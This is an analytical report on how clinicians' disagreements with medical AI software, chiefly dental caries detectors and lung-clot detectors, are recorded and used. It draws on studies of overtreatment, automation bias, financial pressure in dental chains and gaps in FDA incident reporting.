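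This design can catch the dentist's errors as well as the software's. If the dentist is wrong, disagreement with the software brings in someone who may correct the mistake. If the dentist is right and the software is wrong, the software cannot change the dentist's answer, and the disagreement is recorded. This record gives the maker much better feedback than an ordinary override, because it shows what the dentist thought before the software could influence them.

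The second opinion can also be wrong. On the disputed cases, the first student's average F1 was only 0.289, so the first student must usually have been wrong. The second student changed the answer in only 43.5% of these cases, so in some of the others, both students must have agreed on a wrong answer when the software was correct. Even when the researchers simulated software that was never wrong, the average F1 rose only to 0.729, because the second student could repeat the first one's mistake.

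Nobody calls a second dentist when the first one and the software make the same error. More accurate software would reduce these shared errors, but the design would still miss those that remain. The software alone scored 0.71, so the students would have done better on average by accepting all its predictions. The reasons for hiding the predictions are that the software may perform worse in a new clinic and that hiding them keeps the dentist's judgment independent.

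*AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading* (Brancato, Magni and colleagues, 2025) offers some support from breast screening, where two radiologists often read each image. In its simulations, using AI as an independent second reader raised sensitivity without lowering specificity.

Nobody in Copenhagen had to treat a patient on the basis of a second opinion, and the second students didn't know that anyone had questioned the first answer. A dentist asked for a second opinion in practice would know the case was in dispute, and might search harder or become too ready to overrule a colleague. Many dentists also work alone, so they would need an outside network of dentists to consult, as Dascalu and colleagues propose. At a disagreement rate of 30%, they would need to consult it about six of every 20 cases.

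## When a marked finding becomes a treatment: the Berlin trial and a disputed gum diagnosis

A dentist who correctly agrees that a tooth has decay can still harm the patient by drilling it when it only needed watching. Most reader studies can't detect this mistake because they end once the dentist has found the disease. In the Berlin trial that tracked dentists' eye movements, the dentists also said how they would treat each lesion.

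### More decay found, and more drilling

Sarah Mertens and colleagues at Berlin's Charité hospital published the trial's main results in 2021. According to Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues, the 22 dentists said aloud where they saw decay and what they would do about it, both with and without dentalXrai Pro, while an assistant took notes.

Arsiwala-Scheppach (2024) reports in a dissertation that sensitivity rose from 72% to 81% when dentists had the software, and that they chose invasive treatment, such as a filling, significantly more often. They also chose non-invasive treatment more often.

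The improvement was in detecting decay in the enamel. According to DrBicuspid's *AI system improves dentists' ability to detect caries*, the researchers thought the software helped dentists spot minute changes and that dentists needed no help with obvious ones. Dental Tribune's *Study highlights how artificial intelligence can be used for detection of caries* quotes their warning that better sensitivity may increase the risk of overtreatment. The warning went against the commercial interest of the researcher who had co-founded the software's maker.

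Newly found deep decay is unlikely to explain the additional invasive choices, because the software did not significantly improve the detection of deep decay. Some of these choices probably concerned enamel lesions, or lesions that the dentists would otherwise have found but only monitored. To learn how many of the invasive choices were mistakes, researchers would have to decide on the right treatment for each lesion and compare the dentists' choices with it. In Munich, where dentists marked fewer teeth when they used the software, Pul and colleagues found slightly more conservative choices.

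### Why a correct mark can lead to the wrong treatment

Decay in the enamel often grows slowly, and it can stop if the patient cleans the tooth well and uses fluoride. Drilling for a filling can't be undone. To reach decay between two teeth, the dentist usually has to drill through healthy tissue, and when the filling wears out, its replacement is often larger. Augustín and Siebert describe a long shift in dentistry from routine drilling towards monitoring and prevention. For their patient's enamel lesion, the dentist combined the fluoride varnish with instruction in cleaning between the teeth and a check every six months.

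The right treatment also depends on the patient. In *Dentistry's Trust Problem*, Schuhmacher (2026), a dentist and Pearl's director of clinical AI, describes a small area of decay in someone who visits every six months and looks after their teeth. Schuhmacher might monitor it, while another dentist might treat it to prevent later problems. If the patient had extensive decay and hadn't seen a dentist for years, both might treat it immediately. The software could draw the same mark in either case.

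Better detection can increase drilling even if dentists don't change how they treat the lesions they find. Suppose a dentist's patients have 100 enamel lesions that all need only preventive care. Without software, the dentist finds 40 and drills 10% of them, which makes four needless fillings. With software, the dentist finds 60 and still drills 10%, which makes six. The number of lesions that receive the right preventive care also rises, from 36 to 54. Clinician review can't prevent the two extra fillings by catching false marks, because all the marks are correct.

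### Whether patients gain in the long run

*Cost-effectiveness of AI for caries detection* (Schwendicke, Mertens and colleagues, 2022) estimated the lifetime consequences of the Berlin dentists' choices. It used a Markov model, in which a tooth has a probability in each period of moving from one condition to another, such as from decayed to filled or lost. The model started with 31-year-olds' back teeth and the trial's detection and treatment rates, then simulated later repairs, tooth loss and replacement, with costs taken from German fee lists.

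Patients kept their teeth for an average of 49 years with or without the software, and the average cost was €330 either way. The software was more cost-effective in 41% of the simulations and less cost-effective in 43%. Schwendicke and colleagues concluded that more invasive treatment had cancelled the possible benefit of finding more decay. They suggested that software should help dentists manage lesions as well as detect them.

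This is a projection from choices that dentists made while looking at X-rays, without a patient present. But it shows why greater accuracy needn't improve health. *Economic evaluation of AI-based oral disease screening*, a review, contrasts the trial with earlier modelling studies. In one of these, *Cost-effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Proximal Caries Detection*, Schwendicke, Rossi and colleagues (2020) compared a program that had a sensitivity of 75% with dentists, whose sensitivity was 36%. A trial can also record what dentists do with the additional findings.

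The Dutch trial run by Radboud University Medical Center, in which dentists switch between reading with and without software, should give a clearer answer about treatment. MedPath lists a target of 25 dentists, who will choose between no treatment, non-invasive treatment and a filling for each lesion. The researchers will compare these choices with a reference standard for treatment, so they can distinguish needless fillings from necessary ones. The trial was due to finish in June 2026, but its registry entries still list it as not yet recruiting, and no results seem to have appeared.

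### A gum treatment that other dentists advised against

Joanna Stern, a technology journalist, encountered the problem as a patient while researching a book about using AI for almost everything. On the podcast The Jordan Harbinger Show, she described visiting a new dental practice that used Pearl's software. The staff showed her the software's marks on her X-rays, which indicated tartar (calculus) build-up, and proposed a four-session deep cleaning for a couple of thousand dollars.

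A deep cleaning removes plaque and calculus from the roots below the gum line. Dentists use it mainly to treat periodontitis, a gum disease that destroys the bone around the teeth. An X-ray can show calculus and lost bone, but the dentist has to use a probe to measure how far the gum has come away from the tooth.

Stern had never needed a deep cleaning before and went to another dentist, who had the same software. He saw that the software had marked tartar, took his own measurements and said that an ordinary cleaning would do. Landymore reports in *Dentists Are Using AI to Scare Patients Into Unnecessary Dental Work* that Stern consulted several dentists, who all thought the problem was less serious than the software's output suggested. Stern never had the deep cleaning. The software had also shown a cavity, and Stern accepted that it was real and had it filled.

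Pearl's chief executive, Tanz (2026), replied in *AI in Dentistry* in May 2026, arguing that the other dentists had disputed only the treatment, not the software's analysis or the diagnosis. Stern's account supports the claim about the analysis, since the second dentist agreed that the tartar was there. The claim about the diagnosis is much less convincing, because tartar alone doesn't establish that a patient has gum disease serious enough for a deep cleaning. The dentists who advised against the treatment may well have rejected that diagnosis. Tanz also cites a study in which the software was 94% accurate, but that figure is for caries, not gum disease.

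Tanz points out that dentists often disagree, and mentions a Pearl survey in which 136 dentists read 11 X-rays and never agreed unanimously. Unanimity is an extreme test with so many readers. Even if each dentist independently had a 99% chance of giving the standard answer, all 136 would give it only about a quarter of the time. Tanz also says that dentists agreed on any given disease less than half the time, which is more worrying and applies to second opinions too.

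### What a patient's second opinion can correct

The case shows that dentists can accept the same mark and recommend very different treatments. It doesn't show that the deep cleaning was unnecessary, let alone that unnecessary cleanings are common, because nobody has published the measurements from either practice, no independent examiner settled the dispute, and Stern's interviews and Pearl's replies leave out the first dentist's reasons.

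The second dentist also knew what the software had marked, unlike the second readers in the Copenhagen experiment, who never saw the software's output. A dentist might be more cautious with a patient who is already suspicious, or more eager to win a new customer by offering a cheaper plan.

Second opinions can reveal a pattern when many patients seek them. In an investigation by KFF Health News and CBS News, ten experts said they had each seen multiple patients whose dentists had recommended a mouthful of unnecessary implants. Those cases did not involve AI. Patients are also more likely to question a treatment that costs thousands of dollars than a single filling, so second opinions may not catch small errors.

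A patient's second opinion gives the software's maker little useful feedback. In Stern's case, the first practice's records might show only that a patient declined treatment. The second dentist had no false mark to reject, because the tartar was real. Pearl did learn of the dispute, but it was responding to her book and a podcast interview, and its replies don't mention a report from a dentist. To learn from such cases, the maker would need the gum measurements and the reason for the different treatment plan as well as the X-ray.

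### How payment can weaken the dentist's check

Stern also described pressure on dentists to act on the marks. Landymore reports that employees of dental practices told Stern their bosses could now see the AI findings and would ask why a dentist hadn't drilled a tooth or sold a gum treatment. On the podcast, Stern linked this pressure to dental service organisations (DSOs), companies that buy or manage dental practices, often with private equity money. StationLM's *Does Anyone Want AI Wearables?* (2026) transcribes another interview, in which she first spoke of "many practices" and then corrected this to "some".

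Some dentists have made similar complaints. Dentaltown's *AI in Dental Radiographs*, which summarizes a dentists' forum discussion, mentions several DSO employees who felt pressure from non-clinical staff, especially office managers. People with a grievance are more likely to join such a discussion, so neither source shows how widespread the practice is.

The makers do sell tools that could be used in this way. Overjet offers dental chains a product that compares disease on X-rays with the treatment that practices provide. It shows managers "missed opportunities for care", such as a low rate of planned crowns, and lets them view individual patients' X-rays. Overjet presents this as a way to improve patients' health, and it could help a chain find neglected disease. Pearl's *Refine your periodontal case management with AI assistance* tells dentists that the software can help them explain why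 a patient needs a deep cleaning. It lists "better case acceptance" among the benefits, meaning that more patients agree to the treatment a dentist proposes.

A practice that charges for each treatment loses a fee when its dentist rejects a false mark. The dentist may also have to explain to a patient or manager why a red box on the screen doesn't matter. If the dentist accepts the mark, the practice can charge for a filling, and a patient who had no pain can't tell that the tooth was healthy. This can influence even an honest dentist, because many marks are ambiguous and it is easier to believe the interpretation that earns a fee.

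Managers who review only untreated marks make this worse, because they question dentists who reject marks but not those who fill healthy teeth. In the Cyprus test by Giannakopoulos and colleagues, the software marked 218 surfaces, of which 141 were decayed. If a manager had demanded treatment for 90% of the marks, dentists would have treated 196 surfaces, at least 55 of them healthy. Some of the rest would have had early decay that needed no drilling.

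The resulting records would also mislead the maker. A dentist who drills into a healthy tooth may realise the mistake but has little reason to record it. The maker would then see a mark followed by a filling, which makes the mark look correct.

Financial pressure on dentists is much older than this software. KFF Health News' *Why Your Dentist Might Seem Pushy* describes dentists who recommend needless or overpriced treatment to make up for low insurance payments, though it says most dentists are ethical. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *Private Equity Drills into the Dental Care Industry* (2021), a critical report on dental chains, blames payment arrangements between DSOs and dentists for overtreatment.

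Regulators have tried to weaken these incentives. Aspen Dental, an American chain, settled with New York's attorney general in 2015 after being accused of pressing staff to sell more, according to ADA News' *California attorney general reaches settlement with Aspen Dental over corporate practice claims*. The newer Californian settlement bars Aspen's management company from basing its fees on a practice's revenue, sales or profits, and restricts bonuses tied to them, according to Ropes & Gray's *California AG Settlement with Aspen Highlights Heightened Scrutiny of CPOD Structures* (2026). Neither source links these cases to AI, but rules like California's would also reduce the reward for accepting a false mark.

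Insurance can have the opposite effect. Dentists on the Dentaltown forum worried that insurers would refuse payment when AI didn't support the dentist's diagnosis. A dentist who finds decay that the software missed might then have trouble getting paid for treating it.

### The case that dentists treat too little

Defenders of the software can reply that overtreatment is the smaller problem, because dentists leave so much disease untreated. Caldwell and colleagues cite a review of 117 studies in which dentists found on average only 24% of the decay between teeth when early lesions were included. Jordan Harbinger, who interviewed Stern, had the opposite experience to hers. When a new dentist told him he needed a deep cleaning, he suspected a sales pitch, but a second dentist agreed. His previous dentist had let calculus build up for years.

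Pearl (2026) makes this argument on a much larger scale. It ran its software on 26 million X-rays from 15 million American patients and counted an average of 6.07 decayed teeth per patient, compared with 0.7 in a federal survey that relies on mirrors and probes. Its counts of missing and restored teeth were close to the survey's, which Pearl considers evidence that its method works.

Those counts show that the software recognises gaps and fillings, which are far easier to see than early decay. For decay, Pearl treats the software's own marks as the truth, so the total includes false positives. It also includes decay that hasn't yet made a hole, which the survey's examiners could hardly see and which often needs only monitoring. Pearl says the true rate of untreated decay is at least 4.5 times the government's estimate of 21% of adults, which would be about 95%. Even if that rate were right,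 it wouldn't mean that nearly every adult needed a filling.

Undertreatment is still a serious concern, and software that finds early decay could reduce it if dentists responded with fluoride and regular checks. Pearl could find out whether they do by following the patients whose teeth its software marked and counting how many lesions stopped growing, how many got worse and how many a dentist filled anyway.

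## Recorded disagreement over five years: lung scans in an American hospital system

Hospital radiologists write a report on every scan, so researchers can compare the reports with the software's output years later without having asked anyone for feedback. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) did this in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* for CT scans of patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. No dental study of this kind seems to exist.

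The data cover 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists interpreted between 2012 and 2024 at eight sites of one hospital system. The sites introduced the same AI product between August 2019 and July 2022, so many of the scans predate its use. All the findings about disagreement come from the 53,880 scans for which the software's output exists.

### Inferring disagreement from reports

When the software detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displayed an orange alert with a preview of the suspicious spot. Other scans kept their place and had a grey indicator. The radiologist then wrote and signed a report as usual, without having to accept or reject the software's result.

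Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues later used a text-analysis program to work out from each report whether the radiologist had diagnosed a clot. They obtained the software's yes-or-no answers from its maker and matched the two. The published percentages correspond to roughly these numbers of scans:

| | Radiologist reported a clot | Radiologist reported no clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a clot | 4,806 | 938 | 5,744 |
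| Software flagged nothing | 846 | 47,290 | 48,136 |
| Total | 5,652 | 48,228 | 53,880 |

The average radiologist agreed with 84% of the positive results and 97% of the negative results. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily than positive ones. The gap is weak evidence for this because most patients had no clot. A radiologist who reported clots in a random 10.5% of scans, the actual rate, would agree with 89.5% of the negative results and only 10.5% of the positive ones.

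The counts look much more balanced. Radiologists rejected 16% of the software's flags, and the software failed to flag 15% of the clots that radiologists reported.

A signed report also doesn't show how the radiologist reached the diagnosis. The typical radiologist had already opened nearly all of the flagged scans when the alert arrived, so some had probably formed an opinion by then. If the alert changed a radiologist's mind, the record shows only agreement.

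### Radiologists who reject half of the flags

Some radiologists rejected about half of the flags they received, while others rejected almost none. In the first year, the most sceptical 5% rejected at least about 65% of their flags. That threshold fell to about 30% by the second year and rose to about 50% by the fifth.

Much of this spread could be chance, because many radiologists saw very few flags. The half of the group who read the fewest scans read about 1,900 scans between them, which works out at two or three flags each over the whole period. If every radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting a flag, about half of those who received four flags would reject none, and one in eight would reject at least two. A hospital that singled out radiologists by their rejection rates would often be reacting to one or two scans.

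Women rejected 11.6% of positive flags on average and men 18.0%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.037). Experience had no clear effect, whereas in the mammography experiment very experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions. The two results are compatible because the lung study counted all rejections, not only correct ones.

The software's maker also logged whether a radiologist moved the mouse over an alert. Radiologists who did this for about 8% of alerts and those who did it for about 45% both rejected 19% of the flags, while those who did it for 26% rejected 9%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least engaged radiologists ignored the alerts and relied on their own reading, while the most engaged examined the software's evidence and found reasons to reject it. If so, the same rejection rate can come from ignoring the software or from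 checking it carefully, and a maker would want to treat those rejections very differently.

### Why the rejections declined

In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the positive flags. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. They disagreed with 2–3% of negative results throughout.

The radiologists may have learned that patients whose flags they had doubted did have clots, and adjusted their trust to match the software's real accuracy. They may equally have become more deferential, which would be automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider both explanations possible, and add that a hospital's wish to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits may have encouraged agreement with the software.

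Two invented hospitals show why the rejection rate can't settle the matter. In each, the software flags 100 scans a year.

| | Correct flags rejected | False flags rejected | False flags accepted | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, year 1 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 30 |
| Hospital A, year 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Hospital B, year 1 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Hospital B, year 2 | 0 | 12 | 18 | 12 |

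Recorded disagreement falls from 30% to 12% at both hospitals. At hospital A it falls because radiologists stop dismissing real clots, while at hospital B it falls because they start accepting false detections. As a result, 18 patients a year at hospital B may take blood thinners they don't need.

The overall diagnosis rate doesn't distinguish learning from deference either. In both cases, radiologists who accept an extra 18% of flags should diagnose clots in about two percentage points more of their scans, but the rate was 10.1% before the software arrived and 10.3% afterwards. A change in the patients may have masked a rise, because the share of scans from emergency departments grew from 56% to 75%, and clots tend to be less common there than among inpatients. Alternatively, the software's false flags may have become rarer, in which case radiologists could reject fewer flags without changing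 their standards. The product's interface improved over the period, although its core functions reportedly stayed the same.

Radiologists were active for an average of only 1.7 years after the software arrived, so the second-year figures partly describe different people. Four of the eight sites adopted the software more than a year after the first, which could also have shifted the average.

Death rates also can't show that the growing agreement was harmless. Deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, but the increase is more than five times its standard error (the usual measure of its statistical uncertainty). The rise can't be attributed to the software, because the later period included the COVID-19 pandemic and more emergency patients.

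### What a second scan can settle

If the radiologist and the software disagree, a later scan might show which was right. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked for second scans among 35,896 patients who had a first scan with the software in use. Only 1,375 of them (3.8%) had another within 30 days.

The radiologist and the software had disagreed about very few of those patients. The published percentages correspond to 48 patients in whom only the radiologist had found a clot and 26 in whom only the software had.

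| First scan | Second scan: both found a clot | Only the radiologist did | Only the software did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist found a clot (48) | 7 | 15 | 0 | 26 |
| Only the software found a clot (26) | 8 | 1 | 0 | 17 |

In 26 of the 48 patients (54%), neither found a clot on the second scan. The radiologist may still have been right about the first scan, because patients diagnosed with a clot normally receive blood thinners, and the clot may have gone by the second. Among returning patients in whom both had found a clot on the first scan, both found one again in only 36%.

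Treatment is less of a problem for the 26 patients whose flags the radiologist had rejected, because they probably weren't treated for a clot. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in nine of them on the second scan. The first radiologist may have wrongly dismissed some of these clots, and others may have formed between the scans.

These patients also aren't typical, since a doctor had a reason to scan them again. The second scan isn't judged independently, because the same software reads it, along with a radiologist who may know about the first result.

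### Asking experts who was right

Radiologists at Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, used a clot detector made by Aidoc on 32,501 lung scans, and their reports matched its output in 97.8% of cases. Chest radiologists settled every disagreement, siding with the original radiologist in 88.7% of them, according to *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026). They sided with the original radiologist in 85.6% of the cases where only the software had found a clot, and in 89.8% of the cases where only the radiologist had found one.

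These overrides were correct far more often than those in the Barrett's oesophagus experiment, where only about a quarter were. Because the reliability of overrides as evidence of software errors varies, a hospital has to adjudicate a sample of its own to learn how often they are correct.

Verdicts on who was right can also change. In *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, Carey describes a December 2024 presentation in which the Northwell researchers reported that the software had been right in 23% of the disagreements. The published figure was 11.3%, and neither report explains the change.

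Northwell's review would have been more informative about deference if specialists had also examined the flags that radiologists accepted. In the invented hospital B, all the harm occurs among accepted flags. By reviewing accepted and rejected flags from each year, the researchers could have told whether radiologists were getting better at judging flags or just accepting more of them.

### What radiologists say about conflicting results

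The decline in rejections suggests that radiologists came to trust the software, or at least to go along with it. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read head scans remotely for a national service and had a different program, CINA, to detect bleeding in the brain. Half of them trusted it when it agreed with their interpretation, but only two (3.1%) trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

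This is consistent with the 84% acceptance of flags in the lung study, where radiologists may have accepted most flags because they could see the clot themselves. The survey question covers only cases where the radiologist started with a different opinion, and signed reports don't identify those cases. The products may also differ in quality, since only 12 of the 65 radiologists considered CINA's false alarms acceptably rare.

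Only four of the radiologists said they looked less thoroughly after a negative result. That is mild evidence against growing deference to the software, but people may not notice such a habit or may not want to admit it. Del Gaizo and colleagues warn against treating the answers as a measure of behaviour. About a third of the radiologists felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the software, as radiologists in the aneurysm study also described.

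Some radiologists also complained that the software's result arrived late or not at all. If a flag appears after the radiologist has signed the report, the record contains a disagreement between the software and the report even though nobody rejected the flag.

### Programs that search reports for discrepancies

Hospitals can run the same comparison continuously. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, prefer it to asking for feedback because radiologists often resist requests to verify the AI's results and comply poorly. The team used nine language models to classify 29,766 head-scan reports from fourteen hospitals by whether their conclusions described bleeding in the brain. They then compared these classifications with the output of a commercial bleeding detector.

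The language models also made errors. Many misclassified bleeding in the scalp as bleeding inside the skull, because the instructions had not distinguished the two clearly enough. Human reviewers checked 1,726 reports, mostly those that seemed to disagree with the detector, and found 236 (14%) too ambiguous or incomplete to classify. If a report's conclusion is only "no change", for example, the reader can't tell whether there was bleeding to begin with.

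Even a low rate of reading errors can badly distort a disagreement rate when real disagreements are rare. If a program misread 1% of the reports in the lung study, it would create about 520 false disagreements, compared with the 1,784 the study counted.

Comparing radiologists' reports with the software's results can also protect patients if it happens quickly enough. *Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes a system that covered 111,674 urgent CT scans read alongside Aidoc's software for brain bleeding, lung clots and neck fractures. The system alerted a quality team when the software had found a high probability of disease, the report was negative and the radiologist hadn't looked at the software's output. Only 46 scans met all three conditions, and 26 of them (57%) were real misses. In 85% of these misses, staff corrected the report and documented that they had passed on the finding within 24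 hours of the report being signed.

At Northwell, the software was right about only 14% of the flags that radiologists had left out of their reports. The two systems covered different diseases, but the gap makes sense because a radiologist who examines a flag and rejects it usually has a reason, whereas one who never looked at it may have missed the disease. Logging whether the clinician viewed the output therefore makes a disagreement much more useful.

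Without such a filter, reviewers can have a very large workload. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes a program that compared AI results with the reports on 25,104 chest X-rays from two institutions. The program found discrepancies in 20.1% of cases at one institution and 24.6% at the other, 5,289 in all. Topff and colleagues report clinically relevant missed findings in only 0.1% of the X-rays, or about 25, so a radiologist would have to review roughly 200 discrepancies for each one.

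### What the comparison detects and what it misses

This method's great advantage is that clinicians don't have to click anything. It includes every scan that has both a report and an AI result, whereas voluntary feedback comes mainly from people who are annoyed or unusually conscientious. But in the lung study, about 14% of the scans taken after the software was introduced had no AI result on record, so they couldn't be included.

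A sudden rise in disagreement can reveal that something has changed, such as a new scanner that produces images the software handles badly. A steady rate does not guarantee that the software is still performing as well as before. Suppose 10 of every 100 flags are false and radiologists reject nine of them. Later the software deteriorates and 20 are false, but the radiologists have become less critical and still reject only nine. They now accept 11 false flags instead of one, yet the recorded rate of disagreement is the same.

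The comparison also can't reveal errors that the radiologist and the software share. Both found no clot in 47,290 of the lung scans. If both had missed a clot in 0.5% of them, that would be 236 patients, a few of whom might return for another scan. Among patients who returned after both had found nothing, 13% had a second scan on which at least one of them reported a clot, though some of those clots were probably new.

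Northwell's radiologists reportedly found 99.2% of the clots with the software's help. Because the specialists reviewed only the scans on which the radiologists and the software disagreed, a clot that both missed would not lower that figure.

### What a dental version would need

Dental records often lack a full written report on each X-ray, so a program would have little text to compare with the software's marks. A chart may list the teeth that need treatment but not describe what the dentist saw on the others. If a tooth has no entry, the dentist may have judged it healthy, decided to monitor early decay or never looked at it closely.

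Treatment records are a poor substitute for recorded disagreement. The dentist in the Slovak case filled one tooth and put fluoride varnish on its neighbour, although both had decay. A program that looked only for fillings would count the software's mark on the first tooth as accepted and its mark on the second as rejected.

Northwell's reports are a better model. According to Carey, radiologists had to fill in a field stating whether there was a clot, and a program checked that entry against the report's text. Dentists could similarly record a finding for each tooth surface, separately from the treatment plan. But radiologists reading a lung scan have one main question to answer, while the Cyprus test of Diagnocat had about 15 surfaces on each bitewing. Filling in a field for every surface would take so long that dentists might accept default answers. Recording only the decayed surfaces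 and confirming once that the rest look healthy would be quicker, though it would show less about how carefully the dentist had looked.

The clinic would also have to save the software's original marks, its version and threshold, and when the marks appeared and the dentist made each entry. If the software overwrites its marks when the dentist edits them, the clinic can't compare the two. Ideally, the dentist would record findings before the marks appear.

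Even with such records, a clinic could adjudicate only a sample of the disagreements, because they would be far more frequent than in the lung study. A dentist who always matched the Cyprus experts would have disagreed with Diagnocat on 129 surfaces across 100 bitewings, compared with about three disagreements per 100 lung scans.

Dentists do have one advantage in finding out whether they or the software were right. Decay between the teeth usually changes slowly and doesn't vanish after a few weeks of medication, and many patients have new bitewings taken every year or two. If the next X-ray shows clearly deeper decay on a surface the dentist judged healthy, the software's earlier mark was probably correct. This check works only for teeth the dentist left alone, because a filling removes the evidence.

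## What users' reports have revealed: the US device incident database

When a clinician corrects the software, the correction normally stays in the records of one clinic or hospital. Finding a national pattern requires collecting reports from many places. The FDA does this for all medical devices in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database, which receives more than two million reports a year. The database contained three reports in total for the category that includes Pearl's Second Opinion and Overjet Caries Assist, according to one tally.

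### Who has to report, and what

According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events to the FDA. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. Reporting is voluntary for patients and individual health professionals, including a dentist who notices a false mark.

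Each report names the device and classifies the event as a malfunction, an injury or a death. It also has fields for the date, the place and the reporter's occupation, and a written account of what happened.

In March 2026, the FDA announced that a new system, AEMS, would replace MAUDE in May. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Morgan Lewis, states that AEMS provides device reports dating back to 1986, while MAUDE covers only the last decade. This makes reports easier to find, but unreported events are still missing.

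### Why a missed diagnosis fits the database badly

MAUDE works best when a device visibly breaks. *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (2026) counts 8,617 reports on one type of catheter, which doctors use to pull clots from blood vessels. In 2,806 of the reports, part of the device had broken or come off.

Software that misses a decayed surface appears to work normally, because it still opens the X-ray and draws its other marks. The FDA cleared Overjet Caries Assist on evidence that it found 76.6% of the decayed surfaces on bitewings, so a single miss is within its expected performance and hard to call a malfunction.

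Babic and colleagues make the same point about probabilities. If a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the program may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients an 80% chance each and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong. Detecting this requires the results for all 100 patients, but a MAUDE report normally describes one event.

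A miss can also take a long time to cause harm. In one case that Babic and colleagues found, a patient had a negative result in January 2019 on a heart test with HeartFlow, a program that simulates blood flow in the arteries. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the result had been wrong. The company reported an injury to the FDA, but after investigating, it attributed the error to an analyst and not the software.

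Severe chest pain sends people to hospital, where doctors may review an earlier test, but decay that the software missed may cause no pain for a year or more. When it does, the dentist will probably treat it as a new cavity, and few dentists would consider it a serious injury.

### What the reports on AI devices contain

Babic and colleagues started from the FDA's list of about 950 AI devices. Their final dataset had 823 devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Much of the basic information was missing, more often than in reports on devices in general:

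| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the event | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

A home blood glucose meter and a machine that identifies bacteria accounted for 594 of the 943 reports (63%). According to the paper's text, fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of reports, but the four largest categories in its table make up only 82%.

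The classifications were also unreliable. Two reports recorded a death, both in users of the glucose meter, but neither gave any indication that the meter had contributed. Many of the problems recorded as malfunctions of the meter were users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. Babic and colleagues concluded that the system is insufficient for assessing the safety and effectiveness of AI devices.

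Even a complete report may not show whether the AI contributed to the event. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an analysis of 266 events from MAUDE, of which 82% involved problems acquiring the data that the AI needed and only 11% involved problems with the device itself, including its algorithm. Researchers also have trouble finding the relevant reports. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains that device categories have no codes specific to AI, and that automated text analysis was not accurate enough to replace reading the reports.

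Poor reporting also affects devices that don't use AI. *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025) summarises a study of reports on all devices from September 2019 to December 2022. More than a million of these reports were late or lacked a valid date.

### Almost no reports on software that reads images

Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* counts reports and recalls for each category of stand-alone AI software. Hardian is a consultancy that works on the regulation of medical AI.

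| Category of software (FDA product code) | Incident reports | Recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation of blood flow in the heart (PJA) | 137 | 0 |
| Radiotherapy planning (MUJ) | 136 | 45 |
| General processing of medical images (LLZ) | 106 | 10 |
| Image analysis, including Second Opinion and Overjet Caries Assist (MYN) | 3 | 0 |
| Six other categories | 1 each | 0 |
| Ten other categories, with 244 products | 0 | 0 |

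The ten categories without any reports include software that detects suspected cancers, finds fractures and alerts radiologists to urgent scans.

Some manufacturers have high counts in this table because they look for and report problems diligently, so a less diligent company would look safer. For example, the maker of RayStation, a radiotherapy planning program, reported small issues more than 90 times. HeartFlow regularly reviews its own results and reports possible false negatives.

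The zero counts are not exact. Babic and colleagues found two reports for the urgent-scan category, where Hardian lists none, and seven for a program that predicts low blood pressure, where Hardian lists one. Earlier counts for software were also low. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 reports under software product codes among the 5.1 million that MAUDE received from 2015 to 2019, or about one in 24,000.

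Hardian doesn't describe the three reports in the dental software's category, so they could concern false marks, missed findings or a program that wouldn't start. Some may not be about dentistry. Hardian labels the category as dental, but its name in the FDA record for Second Opinion is "Analyzer, Medical Image", which could cover other products.

Hardian also gives no date for its search. It mentions just over 1,500 authorised AI devices, which suggests 2026, because Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted 1,357 up to early December 2025. Babic and colleagues' table, which ends in 2023, has no reports in this category, although the FDA had cleared Second Opinion in March 2022.

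### Whether the software is safe or the errors go unreported

The low counts can't mean that the software makes almost no errors. With the sensitivity and specificity in its 2023 submission, Overjet's software would produce about 45 misses and 12 false marks on 100 bitewings with as much decay as those in the Cyprus test. In a practice that took 2,000 such bitewings a year, it would make more than 1,100 errors annually.

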